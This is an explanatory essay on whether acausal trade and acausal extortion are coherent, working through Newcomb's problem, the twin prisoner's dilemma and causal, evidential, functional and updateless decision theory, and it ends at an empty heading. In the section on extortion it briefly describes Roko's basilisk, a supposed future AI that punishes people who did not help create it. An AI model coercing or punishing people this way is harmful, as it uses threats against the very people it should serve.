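# Acausal trade and acausal extortion: whether they are coherent, and what philosophy had to do with finding them

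## The claim and the concepts it needs

Acausal trade and acausal extortion are ideas from decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. Both concern agents who cannot communicate or affect each other. In acausal trade, each of two such agents does something the other values because it predicts that the other does the same for it. In acausal extortion, one agent threatens the other under the same conditions. Wei Dai cited both ideas in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum on 9 April 2023, to support his suggestion that no civilisation can become truly powerful without being able to do philosophy and being generally motivated by its results. He wrote that philosophy seems to have helped the West to dominate the Earth, and has more recently led to acausal extortion and trade, which "seem promising albeit still highly speculative".

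### Dai's comment

Dai is a computer engineer who made his name in cryptography and digital currency. According to the notes to Forethought's interview with him, *Could AI Help Solve Philosophy*, he has also contributed for many years to decision theory and metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is, how it works and what counts as progress in it.

Dai was replying to Jim Buhler's post "What the Moral Truth might be makes no difference to what will happen". It is the second of five posts in *What values will control the Future?* (Buhler 2023), a sequence that asks which values powerful civilisations are likely to have. Buhler observed that many longtermists (people who give great weight to the far future) hope that an advanced civilisation will eventually act on whatever moral truth there is. He thought this unlikely because seven conditions would all have to be met. Among them, a moral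 truth would have to exist, and the civilisation would have to find it, accept it even if it was highly counterintuitive, and hold to it forever. Buhler added that civilisations that favoured expansion would probably outcompete any that slowed down to get morality right.

Dai opened his reply with a passage from his earlier essay, *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*. It describes a multiverse where most intelligent beings have similar preferences. The passage explains this by supposing that there are facts about what one should prefer, just as there are facts about which decision theory to use, and that species that build intergalactic civilisations tend to discover both kinds of fact. This is one of the essay's six alternatives, and Dai does not claim that it is true.

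Dai then raised a possibility that he thought Buhler had given too little attention, that a civilisation may become truly powerful only if it is both good at philosophy and moved by what it finds. A civilisation could meet the first condition without meeting the second. As evidence, Dai offered a single sentence that lists acausal extortion and trade with logic and science as products of philosophy. He added that he was very uncertain and had little idea what "doing philosophy" consists of. His evidence supports the suggestion only if the ideas of acausal extortion and trade are sound, since a confused idea would not count as a discovery.

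*Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, another essay by Dai, provides a working definition of "doing philosophy" as trying to answer questions for which one has no established method. Dai contrasts this with mathematics, where a proof can end a dispute; in philosophy, perhaps no fixed number of rounds of argument would be enough. Philosophical competence is then the ability of a person, a civilisation or an AI to reach good answers in this way. Decision theory fits the definition well because people who agree on every calculation in a decision problem still disagree about what to choose, and they have no agreed procedure for settling the disagreement.

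### Trade and extortion without contact

*Worrying less about acausal extortion* (Raemon, 2023) quotes an example from Andrew Critch in which two civilisations are so far apart that no signal can pass between them. One cares about the welfare of animals and the other about beautiful paperclips. The first makes some paperclips and the second gives some animals happy lives, each because it expects the other to do the same. The wiki of LessWrong, a forum with a long interest in decision theory, points out that such traders can't rely on reputation, retaliation or the law, which partly keep ordinary traders honest. The two sides need not resemble each other, and each may have to estimate how probable it is that the other exists. The EA Forum's entry *Acausal trade* calls acausal trade a "speculative form of cooperation". *“Fully” acausal trade* uses its title as a name for cases where the agents'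 futures never meet, such as a trade with a copy of you in another universe. A trade with a copy in the next room doesn't qualify, because the two of you will meet after you have both decided.

Suppose that one of the two civilisations is an extortionist. It adopts a policy, meaning a rule for what it does in each situation it might face, of harming what the other values unless the other complies. It cannot announce the threat, so it relies on the target to work out the policy unaided. The best-known story of this kind is Roko's basilisk, in which a future superintelligent AI punishes people who foresaw it and did not help to create it. Raemon reports that the moderators of LessWrong meet a new user who is worried about the basilisk or something like it about once a month. Raemon thinks that such threats do not work on humans.

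### Newcomb's problem

Both stories depend on whether an agent should give weight to things that its choice does not cause. The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives the following version. An agent faces two boxes, an open one that contains $1,000 and a closed one that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor with a good record in such cases put the million in the closed box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take that box alone. She has already made her prediction and left. The agent can take only the closed box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

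| | She predicted one-boxing | She predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, taking both boxes brings in $1,000 more. That is the whole case for two-boxing, and it holds however the predictor chose.

The case for one-boxing starts from what each choice is evidence for. Let p be the probability that the predictor is right, and suppose that it is the same whichever choice the agent makes. One-boxers then find the million with probability p, so their expected payoff in dollars is

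1,000,000 × p.

Two-boxers get $1,000 when the predictor is right about them and $1,001,000 when she is wrong, so theirs is

1,000 × p + 1,001,000 × (1 − p) = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000 × p.

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when the predictor's accuracy, p, exceeds 0.5005. Yudkowsky and Soares use a predictor that is right 99% of the time, so one-boxing has an expected payoff of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000.

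With a threshold of 0.5005, a predictor barely more accurate than a coin toss is enough to bring the two arguments into conflict, so the puzzle does not need a being with superhuman insight. The threshold is this low because the sums in the two boxes are so unequal. If the open box held $900,000, p would have to exceed 0.95 for one-boxing to have the higher expectation.

### Four decision theories

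An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act whose causal effects are best. Nothing she does now can change whether the million is in the box, so she takes both boxes. A good predictor foresees this and leaves the million out, so she usually gets only $1,000.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent chooses the act that would be the best news, counting everything the act is evidence for. Learning that she had taken only the closed box would be excellent news, because it would mean the million was very probably there. So she one-boxes, regardless of why her act and the contents of the box are correlated.

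Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT), in which an agent chooses as if she were fixing the output of her decision procedure everywhere that someone runs or predicts it, including in the predictor's model of her. They compare the agent and the model to two calculators working on the same sum on opposite sides of the world. An FDT agent therefore one-boxes, but unlike the EDT agent, she ignores any correlation that does not run through her decision procedure.

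Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which originated with Dai, an agent chooses a policy and then follows it. She chooses the policy that looks best before she takes her particular observations into account, weighting every environment she might be in by its probability. One-boxing is the better policy against a good predictor, so she one-boxes.

A variant from Gary Drescher shows what is special about the updateless standpoint. The closed box is now transparent too, and the predictor fills it if and only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing two full boxes, will leave the $1,000 behind. A CDT agent who sees the million takes both boxes. So does an EDT agent, because the contents are no longer in doubt and leaving $1,000 behind would just be bad news. A UDT agent leaves the $1,000, since agents with a policy of taking both boxes usually find the second box empty. Yudkowsky and Soares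 say that FDT agents do the same, and they prefer a formulation of FDT in which agents compare policies, which brings it close to UDT.

### Three senses of "coherent"

The question of whether acausal trade and extortion are coherent has three parts: whether the ideas are free of contradiction, whether a defensible decision theory recommends acting on them, and whether real agents could carry them out. The sections below address these in order.

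Mutual prediction might involve a contradiction, because one civilisation's choice depends on its prediction of the other, whose choice depends on a prediction of the first, and so on without end. If each tried to predict the other by simulating it in full, neither simulation would finish. FDT raises a separate logical difficulty, because its followers must consider what would happen if their decision procedure, a fixed mathematical function, gave an output that it does not give. This is much like considering what would happen if 6,288 plus 1,048 did not equal 7,336. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning, and they call this FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. They think the difficulty is technical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be impossible.

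An idea can be consistent even if nobody has reason to act on it. A CDT agent makes no paperclips for a civilisation that she cannot affect, however well each can predict the other. Followers of the other three theories might make some, if the link between the two choices is strong enough and making the paperclips takes few enough resources. Much therefore depends on which theory is right, and how much its followers win does not settle that. Wolfgang Schwarz begins his critique of FDT from the standard view that it would be better to be irrational in some situations, and his first example is blackmail. On that view, two-boxers may be poor and still rational. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that Newcomb's predictor responds only to what she expects an agent to choose, however the agent reasons, so the game is fair and two-boxers are responsible for winning less. Dai leaves open the possibility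 that there are no facts about rationality. In this last alternative of *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, no decision theory does better than its rivals in every situation, and there is no obvious way to say which wins overall.

Whether these ideas could ever make a civilisation more powerful depends on whether real agents could carry out such trades or threats, which is partly a factual question about minds. According to the LessWrong wiki, acausal trade works only between agents clever enough to predict each other, and only if the weaker side can do something that makes the trade worthwhile for the stronger. Humans seem to fall well short of the prediction required. In a 2014 statement that Raemon reprints, Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to set themselves up for blackmail by a future AI, even if they were trying to. Raemon adds that a person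 vaguely imagining some future AI has not modelled it in nearly enough detail for a specific deal, though a brain the size of a planet might be able to. Yudkowsky allowed in the same statement that two AI agents might manage such a deal if they knew enough about each other and were both heavily motivated to cooperate.

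## Why a choice might count where it has no causal effect

A civilisation that makes paperclips for strangers it can never reach uses up resources and causes nothing it values. It has a reason to make them only if its choice has some non-causal bearing on what the strangers do. The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest setting for asking whether a choice can matter in this way. There too, each side does better by withholding help, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both help than if neither does.

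### The dilemma against a near-copy

An agent and a near-copy of her sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each either cooperates or defects and cares only about her own payoff. The table gives the agent's payoffs, and the copy's mirror them.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

The copy reasons much as the agent does, so she makes the same choice with probability p, whichever choice that is. Under EDT, the agent takes her own choice as evidence about the copy's. If she cooperates, the copy cooperates with probability p, so cooperating is worth

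3 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 3p.

If she defects, the copy defects with probability p and otherwise cooperates, so defecting is worth

1 × p + 5 × (1 − p) = 5 − 4p.

Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when 3p is greater than 5 − 4p, so p must exceed 5/7, or about 0.71. If the copy matches her choice nine times in ten, the agent expects 2.7 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting. The threshold can also be expressed as dependence, which is the probability that the copy cooperates if the agent does, minus the probability that it cooperates if she defects. This equals p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, so the dependence must exceed 3/7.

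Yudkowsky and Soares use a perfect twin and much larger stakes. Each twin gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and the other twin gets nothing. These are the sums in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher David Lewis showed in 1979 to have the same structure, so an EDT agent's threshold for cooperating is again 0.5005.

A CDT agent defects at every value of p. Nothing she does can change what happens in the other room, so she assigns the same probability, q, to the copy cooperating whichever option she is evaluating. Cooperating is then worth 3q, and defecting is worth 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q. Defecting is therefore worth 1 + q more, which is at least 1 whatever q is, and p does not appear in the calculation. Two CDT agents end up with 1 each.

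An FDT agent also cooperates with a close enough copy, but she does not treat her act as evidence of what the copy will do. Instead, when she imagines her procedure producing cooperation, she imagines the copy cooperating too, if it runs that procedure. Suppose the copy runs her procedure with probability r and otherwise tosses a coin. If the procedure produces cooperation, the copy cooperates with probability r + (1 − r)/2. If it produces defection, the copy cooperates with probability (1 − r)/2. The difference is r, and the FDT agent cooperates when r exceeds 3/7. When r is exactly 3/7, the copy matches her choice with probability 5/7, so the two theories have the same threshold here.

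EDT and FDT give different answers when the players' choices match for some reason other than a shared procedure. Two strangers might reason quite differently but drink from the same water supply, which contains something that makes people either trusting or suspicious, so that their choices match nine times in ten. An EDT agent who knows only this cooperates, because she expects 2.7 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting. An FDT agent defects, because the stranger would have chosen the same whatever the agent's own procedure produced. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes the three theories as different ways of changing one's picture of the world to fit an imagined act. EDT changes a lot, CDT as little as possible, and FDT somewhere in between.

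*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) treats FDT as CDT with two changes. The agent chooses a decision rule instead of a single act, and she traces the consequences of that choice through logical as well as physical connections. The first change alone leads her to one-box in Newcomb's problem, because her rule physically influences the prediction. Cooperating with a twin also requires the second change, because neither twin's rule physically influences the other's. Acausal trade lacks this physical influence too, so it also depends on the second change, which is the more contested of the two.

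### Superrationality

Douglas Hofstadter used the term "superrationality" for the idea that agents who reason alike should choose as if choosing for all of them. In the prisoner's dilemma against a perfect copy, this means comparing only two outcomes, 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, so a superrational player cooperates. Hofstadter also devised a twenty-player game in which superrational players can end up doing different things.

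The twenty players do not know one another and cannot communicate. Each may claim a billion-dollar prize, but a player gets it only if nobody else claims it. For a CDT player who wants only the money, claiming can never hurt and might win, so she claims. Twenty such players all claim and get nothing, as would twenty players who all refrained.

What they need is a shared rule that can lead to different acts, and a random one will do. Suppose each player claims with probability x. The chance that exactly one of them claims is

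20 × x × (1 − x)^19.

The slope of this expression is 20 × (1 − x)^18 × (1 − 20x), which is positive while x is below 1/20 and negative above it. The best rule for all players to share is therefore to claim with probability 1/20. The chance that someone wins is then (19/20)^19, or about 38%. About 36% of the time nobody claims, and in the remaining 26% of cases two or more players claim and nobody wins. Each player wins about $19 million on average, compared with nothing if all of them reason like the CDT player.

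But the rule is hard to keep. Suppose each player rolls a twenty-sided die and claims only on a 20. A player who rolls a 7 gets nothing if she obeys the rule, but has a 38% chance of a billion dollars if she claims and the other nineteen obey. Everyone who doesn't roll a 20 can reason the same way, and if they all claim, nobody wins. The players do well only if they follow the rule even when their roll means they get nothing.

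### From acts to policies

UDT generalizes this kind of steadfastness. When the agent observes something, she does what her policy prescribes for that observation rather than reconsidering which act would now be best.

Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows what difference this makes. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers her a lift to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 for the driver from a cash machine there. The driver cannot enforce the agreement but detects lies with 99% accuracy. For the agent, being left to die is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, a CDT agent sees nothing to gain by paying. An EDT agent, already safe, would find it bad news to learn that she had paid. Neither can honestly promise the money, so the driver usually leaves both behind. A UDT agent pays, because a policy of paying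 has an expected cost of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,990, while a policy of refusing has an expected cost of 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000.

A harder case is counterfactual mugging, in which a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. On heads, the predictor gives her $10,000, but only if the predictor expects that she would have paid on tails. A policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950, which is half of $10,000 minus half of $100. Suppose the coin lands tails. Unlike the hitchhiker, who owes her life to being someone who pays, this agent gets nothing in the world where she finds herself. According to UDT, she should still pay. *Another attempt to explain UDT* argues that this is because her decision logically affects both the heads world and the tails world. Learning which one she is in does not change the weight she gives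 each.

Critics ask why anyone should keep to a policy that no longer benefits her once she knows her situation. Dai discussed this on LessWrong with Anthony DiGiovanni, who rejects UDT. DiGiovanni said he intrinsically cares only about the real world, and following UDT would mean acting as if he also cared about worlds that do not exist. He takes the standard justification for UDT to be that rationality requires a person's choices at different times to be consistent with one another, and he sees no independent reason to accept that requirement.

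Dai thought this left something unexplained. People who care only about the one real world will still sometimes want to bind their later selves, as the hitchhiker does. Yet the later self knows more about which world is real, and Dai found it puzzling that a sound decision theory should lead the worse-informed self to overrule the better-informed one. DiGiovanni replied that the two selves have different incentives because they are in different positions. At the cash machine, the later self would be better off keeping the money, while the earlier self is better off if the driver expects payment.

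The disagreement is about whether such a conflict between selves is a fault in a decision theory. DiGiovanni's reply explains how the conflict arises, but does not show that a good theory should allow it. Dai's puzzle is a reason to look for a theory without the conflict, but does not show that the person at the cash machine ought to pay. Dai no longer fully endorses UDT. He still thinks it is better than any other specific approach he knows, but says it has many open problems and something may eventually replace it. He added that if his future self follows something like UDT, it will be because that self thinks it is right, not because of any commitment made now.

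### Correlation is not influence

A causal theorist would say that all this rests on a mistake. The copy's choice may be excellent evidence about mine, but I can't influence it. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz accepts that pairs of twins who cooperate fare better than pairs who defect. He denies that this settles what one twin should do, because she can't control her counterpart's choice and does better by defecting whatever that choice is. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, he states the principle behind the parallel argument for two-boxing, which is that you should not choose an act if you know it leaves you worse off than some alternative you can identify.

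Yudkowsky and Soares reply that anyone who reasons from "whatever the other does" has already assumed the causal answer. To compare her two acts while holding the twin's choice fixed, the agent must imagine her own procedure giving a new result in one room and the old result in the other. They liken this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3,159 for a sum whose answer is still 7,336. If she instead holds fixed the link between the twins, cooperating always does better. They argue that each theory defines dominance differently, so dominance cannot decide between the theories.

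Schwarz denies that CDT asks anyone to imagine something impossible. He says that when a causal theorist considers what would happen if she took one box, she imagines a world where her procedure does lead her to take one box and the contents stay as they are. The two sides seem evenly matched on this point. Yudkowsky and Soares show that the dominance argument is not neutral, but their own way of imagining alternatives needs a defence too.

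The philosopher Arif Ahmed raises a different difficulty, which Schwarz discusses in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*. Ahmed argues that whatever makes the principle against choosing a known worse act attractive should also support a similar principle for sequences of choices. CDT appears to violate the sequential principle, because an agent who makes each choice on causal grounds can end up with a sequence she knew to be worse than another available to her. If Ahmed is right, causal theorists cannot rely on the principle for single acts without explaining why it does not extend to sequences.

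Causal theorists can also explain the appeal of cooperation without changing their theory. Schwarz suggests changing what the agent wants, so that she values the copy's payoff as much as her own. If the copy cooperates, the outcome is then worth 6 to her if she cooperates and 5 if she defects. If the copy defects, it is worth 5 if she cooperates and 2 if she defects. She therefore cooperates on purely causal grounds, and Schwarz thinks that natural selection could favour people like her. But a civilisation of this kind would be acting from generosity rather than trading, because it would make paperclips for distant strangers even if it were certain that they would do nothing in return.

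In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill applies CDT to people's characters as well as their acts. Defecting is then the right act, but being a cooperative person may be the right way to be, because people face such dilemmas repeatedly, past cooperation can bring further opportunities, and others can often tell what sort of person one is. These causal benefits are good reasons to be trustworthy among neighbours, but they don't apply to two civilisations that will never have any contact.

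### The smoking lesion

EDT has the opposite problem, since it seems to count too much. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. An agent values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000. If smokers all have the lesion and abstainers never do, EDT gives her the same expected payoffs as in Newcomb's problem, $11,000 for smoking and $990,000 for abstaining. An EDT agent therefore abstains, although abstaining does nothing for her health. Lewis called this sort of reasoning managing the news. A CDT agent smokes, because smoking has no effect on whether she gets cancer. An FDT agent also smokes, because a lesion, unlike a predictor, does not model anyone's decision.

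The best-known defence of EDT is the philosopher Ellery Eells's tickle defence. An agent who craves a cigarette can notice her craving and infer from it that she probably has the lesion. Smoking would add no further evidence, so she may as well smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the defence works here, but they call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it. Schwarz adds that Ahmed and Huw Price have argued convincingly that medical cases of this kind would have to be highly unusual to count against EDT.

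But Yudkowsky and Soares note that a version of EDT that uses this defence to justify smoking also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The same reasoning can remove the evidential reason to cooperate with a near-copy. If the agent can observe her own leaning towards cooperation before she acts, she may already know everything she could learn about the copy from her act. The evidential case for cooperating is strongest for agents who cannot tell how they will choose until they have finished deliberating.

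Yudkowsky and Soares rely more on a case where self-knowledge does not help the EDT agent. An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor known for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true, then considers sending her a letter that asks for $1,000. The predictor sends it only if either the house is sound and she will pay, or the house has termites and she will not pay. An EDT agent who receives the letter pays because, given the letter, paying would mean that the house is sound. But paying has no effect on whether the house has termites, and a clever predictor can keep collecting money from agents like her.

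Comparing policies instead of single acts helps with this case. Let t be the probability of termites before any letter arrives. Agents with a policy of paying receive the letter only when their houses are sound, so the policy costs them an extra $1,000 × (1 − t) on average. A policy of refusing costs nothing extra and doesn't change t. An agent who compared policies by their evidential value would therefore refuse, and she could still cooperate with a near-copy. The termite case thus counts against applying EDT to single acts after the agent has seen the evidence, but less clearly against using correlation as a guide at all.

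### When are two procedures the same?

FDT is meant to avoid these problems by keeping only the correlations that run through a decision procedure. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presents the theory in a peer-reviewed journal, *The Journal of Philosophy*. Like the earlier paper, it relies on the idea that physical systems implementing the same function would still agree if the function's output were different. Much of the criticism is aimed at this idea.

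MacAskill first considers predictors who do not run anyone's decision procedure. A predictor might go by nationality, for example, if Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box. An FDT agent would most naturally treat that as a statistical correlation and take both boxes. Yet the argument for one-boxing did not seem to depend on how the predictor made her prediction. Most ways of predicting people do not involve running their decision procedures, so FDT would recommend one-boxing far less often than its supporters suggest. The same limit applies to trade. An FDT agent may have no reason to help a civilisation that predicts the agent's behaviour from general facts about evolution, without modelling how the agent reasons.

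Abram Demski, a defender of FDT who answered MacAskill in the comments, had some sympathy with this. He would treat such cases as tests that any finished account of FDT must pass, and he doubted that one should always one-box against a predictor with such weak methods.

MacAskill's deeper objection is that there may be no fact about whether two physical processes run the same procedure. He imagines a calculator from a foreign land that is just like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means the same there as here, the machine works out each sum and then reverses the sign of the answer. If the sign marks positive numbers there, the machine runs the same procedure as ours in a different notation. Both descriptions fit everything inside the machine. So whether a predictor has run my procedure depends on how one chooses to interpret her, and FDT gives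 different advice under different interpretations. The problem seems especially awkward for two civilisations that evolved apart and share no notation.

Demski agreed that the lack of a satisfying account is a serious obstacle, but replied that others need one too. For example, whether an organism is suffering seems to him to depend on which computation it is running, and if there is no fact about that, FDT is not the only theory with a problem. This reply will persuade people who already think of minds as computations, but it doesn't provide a way to tell whether a distant civilisation runs her procedure.

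Even with that method, FDT would still need a way to reason from impossible suppositions about the agent's procedure. Schwarz points out that when mathematicians suppose something false, as in a proof by contradiction, they accept whatever follows, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. On that model, falsely supposing that the agent's procedure produces defection would imply both that the copy defects and that it cooperates. Schwarz wonders why FDT does not instead suppose that one is the kind of agent who makes a certain choice, since such agents are at least possible. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* also concludes that FDT needs something like a formal theory of logical causality, which does not yet exist.

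### The bomb in the box

MacAskill's most vivid case against FDT concerns its advice to someone who already knows the facts. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent slowly to death if she takes it. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put a bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. In a note, the predictor wrote that she had predicted Right. She errs only once in a trillion trillion predictions. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never meet another predictor.

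CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. Under FDT, the agent should take Left, because if her procedure produced "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have done so too and there would be no bomb. MacAskill thinks that no decision theory should recommend an option to an agent who is certain that its outcome is worse. In a similar case from Schwarz, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist. He values existing, even miserably, so under FDT he should have children, although he already exists.

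Demski answered that someone who follows FDT in the bomb case has odds of a trillion trillion to one in their favor of saving $100, and that complaining about the one unlucky case is like calling a good bet foolish after losing it. The analogy is imperfect because the agent in front of the boxes can still change their choice, whereas a gambler who has seen the dice can no longer change her bet.

Dai thought one version of the argument does work. If the simulated agent also sees a bomb, an agent who sees a bomb cannot tell whether she is the simulation or the real person. Someone who is selfish in the everyday sense would reason that her choice matters to her only if she is real, and would take Right. UDT cannot produce this choice, because it ranks whole histories of the world without marking any one person as "me". In effect, it requires her to care about her copies, and Dai conceded that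 human values may not be like that.

These cases do little to weaken the argument for cooperating with a near-copy, because the agent with the bomb knows what is in the box, while the agent in the dilemma does not know what the copy will do. Someone could consistently pay the $100 and cooperate with the copy, as EDT recommends. The bomb case instead challenges the updateless practice of acting on the original odds even after one's own observations have changed them. A post of July 2026, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, describes the argument over such recommendations as an impasse between deeply held intuitions, and proposes that the two sides have been trying to do different things.

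### Which theories permit acausal trade

Standard CDT rules out acausal trade, since one side's help never causes the other's. Choosing policies on causal grounds does not change that. A policy can affect the forecasts of predictors who later study the agent, but it cannot influence a civilisation with which contact is impossible. Treutlein (2023) notes in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* that some unusual versions of CDT do allow cooperation with an exact copy, citing work by the philosophers Spohn and Poellinger.

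EDT permits the widest range of trades, because any correlation is enough if it is strong relative to the stakes and the agent's choice tells her something she did not already know. Treutlein models this with Spohn's dependency equilibrium, in which each player's act has the best expected payoff given what that act indicates about the others. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can be such an equilibrium. If the players' choices are independent, a dependency equilibrium is simply a Nash equilibrium, and both players defect.

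Under FDT, an agent can trade only with partners who run its decision procedure or model it, and the theory does not yet specify exactly who those partners are. UDT can require more of a trader than the other theories do. A civilisation might have to give even after learning that it is in a position to give and will get nothing back, because as far as it knew before then, it could as easily have been the one in need. Someone who shares DiGiovanni's view would refuse to give after learning this, but could consistently help a partner whose choice they did not yet know.

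## How two agents could trade without contact

Two civilisations that can never meet would need six steps to trade. Each infers that the other exists, infers what it values, and finds something it can easily provide that the other would value. It then predicts the other's policy, adopts a policy that depends on this prediction, and acts without ever seeing the result.

Let A be Critch's civilisation that cares about animal welfare, and B the one that cares about paperclips. Each can give up 10 units of what it values to create 30 units of what the other values. If both do this, each has a net gain of 20 units.

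### Finding a partner and something to offer it

A has never seen any trace of B, so it must infer B's existence from what it knows about the universe in general. Commenters on *Who's afraid of acausal trades*, a LessWrong post that defends such trades, doubt that this is possible. One thinks it is misleading to say that the two agents model each other in detail, since neither has a description of the other to work from and there are far more possible agents than atoms in the visible universe. Another compares the problem to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is so great. Just as Pascal overlooked rival gods, A may be overlooking many rival partners who want something other than paperclips.

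A similar argument took place under another post, *Help me understand how do multiverse acausal trades work*. A defender of acausal trade replied that A needs only a suitable partner, and could limit its search to beings with similar physics and easily satisfied tastes. A being that most wants some intricate molecular structure might accept a large supply of granite spheres in exchange. The sceptic answered that finding a partner is the difficulty, because A would have to average over all the candidates instead of picking a convenient one. The sceptic allowed that trade might be possible if intelligent agents had no more than about 10^30 plausible sets of preferences between them, but thought this a very special case. The dispute therefore depends largely on how varied minds are, which nobody can yet check.

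Even if A is confident that B exists, it may never think of paperclips. In *Cooperating with aliens and (distant) AGIs*, Nguyen, Aldred and Wasil consider it nearly impossible for humans today to work out an alien civilisation's exact values, but they think broad guesses are feasible. One such guess is that agents who consider this kind of cooperation tend to prefer more resources to fewer. That doesn't help A much, because B can't use resources in A's region. A needs to know what B would like to exist there.

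B must also care about such places. Similarly, people give money to help strangers in countries they will never visit. In the debate about finding partners, one commenter pointed out that we could send a spaceship past an event horizon, where no signal could get back to us, and still care what happened on board.

Trade also requires that each side can help the other without giving up too much of what it values itself. Nguyen and colleagues give several reasons to expect this. A civilisation may get less and less from putting more resources into its own goals at home, it may be better placed than its partner to produce what the partner wants, or a single project may serve both sets of values. They quote an example from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, in which one society pursues happiness and another pursues meaningful relationships. The first could give its people more meaningful relationships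 without making them much less happy. Both societies would benefit if each spent 10% of its time on the other's values.

### When helping pays

The table gives A's net payoffs, and B's mirror them.

| | B helps | B does not help |
|---|---|---|
| A helps | 20 | −10 |
| A does not help | 30 | 0 |

Let h be the probability that B helps if A helps, and n the probability that B helps if A does not. For A, helping is worth

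30h − 10,

and not helping is worth 30n. Helping is better when 30 × (h − n) exceeds 10. The difference h − n is the dependence, so the dependence must exceed 1/3.

Finnveden gives an example with the same proportions in *Asymmetric ECL*. (ECL, or evidential cooperation in large worlds, extends this reasoning to very many distant agents.) Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to give the other $3, and each thinks that paying makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to pay. Each therefore expects to gain 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 by paying.

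A could be almost sure that B will help and still have no reason to help B. Suppose B helps with probability 0.95 if A helps and 0.8 if A does not. The dependence is only 0.15, so helping is worth 18.5 to A and not helping is worth 24. If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.1 instead, the dependence is 0.4, so helping is worth 5 and not helping is worth 3. A should then help, even though the probability that B helps in return is only 0.5.

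A CDT agent in A's position treats B's choice as independent of its own, as it would even if B were a near-copy, so it always calculates that not helping is better by 10 units.

Unconditional generosity does not produce a trade either. Suppose A makes paperclips whatever B does, and B can predict this. B expects 30 units either way and would lose 10 by helping, so it gives nothing. B ends up with 30 and A with −10. A's help gives B a reason to reciprocate only if A would have withheld it from a partner that gave nothing. A therefore needs a conditional policy, such as helping B if and only if it predicts that B will help agents with policies like A's. If B's policy has the same form, each policy refers to the other, and the agents need simulation, proof or a method that takes less computation to work out what the two policies imply together.

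Another difficulty is that A and B do different things. One agent's making paperclips is not obviously evidence that the other is giving animals happy lives. Finnveden suggests that each agent makes a more abstract decision about whether to follow a procedure that looks for a joint policy from which both expect to gain. This decision is much the same for A as for B, even though the procedure assigns them different tasks. Finnveden has doubts, because the agents would be making wild guesses about each other's beliefs, and one agent's crude attempt may not be evidence that a far more sophisticated agent is following the proper version.

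The behaviour of some imagined partners does not depend on what the other agent does. In *Acausal Now*, King proposes that humans could bargain with aliens by writing fiction instead of running simulations. Fans of a story on Earth might build giant cubes to please the aliens in it, and the aliens, who have a story about Earth, would hold a space battle in return. A commenter objected that the author can make the aliens hold the battle regardless of what the humans do, because the story does not describe the aliens in enough detail for their behaviour to depend on the cubes. A has the same problem if it knows B only in outline, since A can imagine B responding however A likes.

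A's doubt about whether B exists also reduces the dependence. If B exists with probability e, and the dependence would be d if A were sure B existed, then A should use e × d. Even if B would always match A's choice, the probability that B exists would have to be above 1/3 for the trade to be worthwhile.

In this example the trade stops abruptly at the threshold because help is all or nothing. Suppose instead that A and B each have one unit of resources to divide between the two goals, and that a share x of the resources produces √x units of value, so that later spending achieves less than earlier spending. Each gives a share s to the other's goal. If A's dependence, after allowing for its doubts, is w, and B gives nothing unless A gives, then A expects

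√(1 − s) + w√s.

Both agents do best if each gives a share w²/(1 + w²) of its resources, which raises A's expected value to √(1 + w²), compared with 1 if neither gives anything. When w is 1, each gives half and expects to be 41% better off. When w is 0.5, each gives a fifth and expects a gain of 12%, and when w is 0.1, the gain is about 0.5%. As w falls, the gain shrinks roughly in proportion to w², because a less dependable partner is both less likely to deliver and worth giving less to. Treutlein finds the same pattern in a fuller model, and a slower decline when value grows with the logarithm of spending.

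### Agreeing on terms without talking

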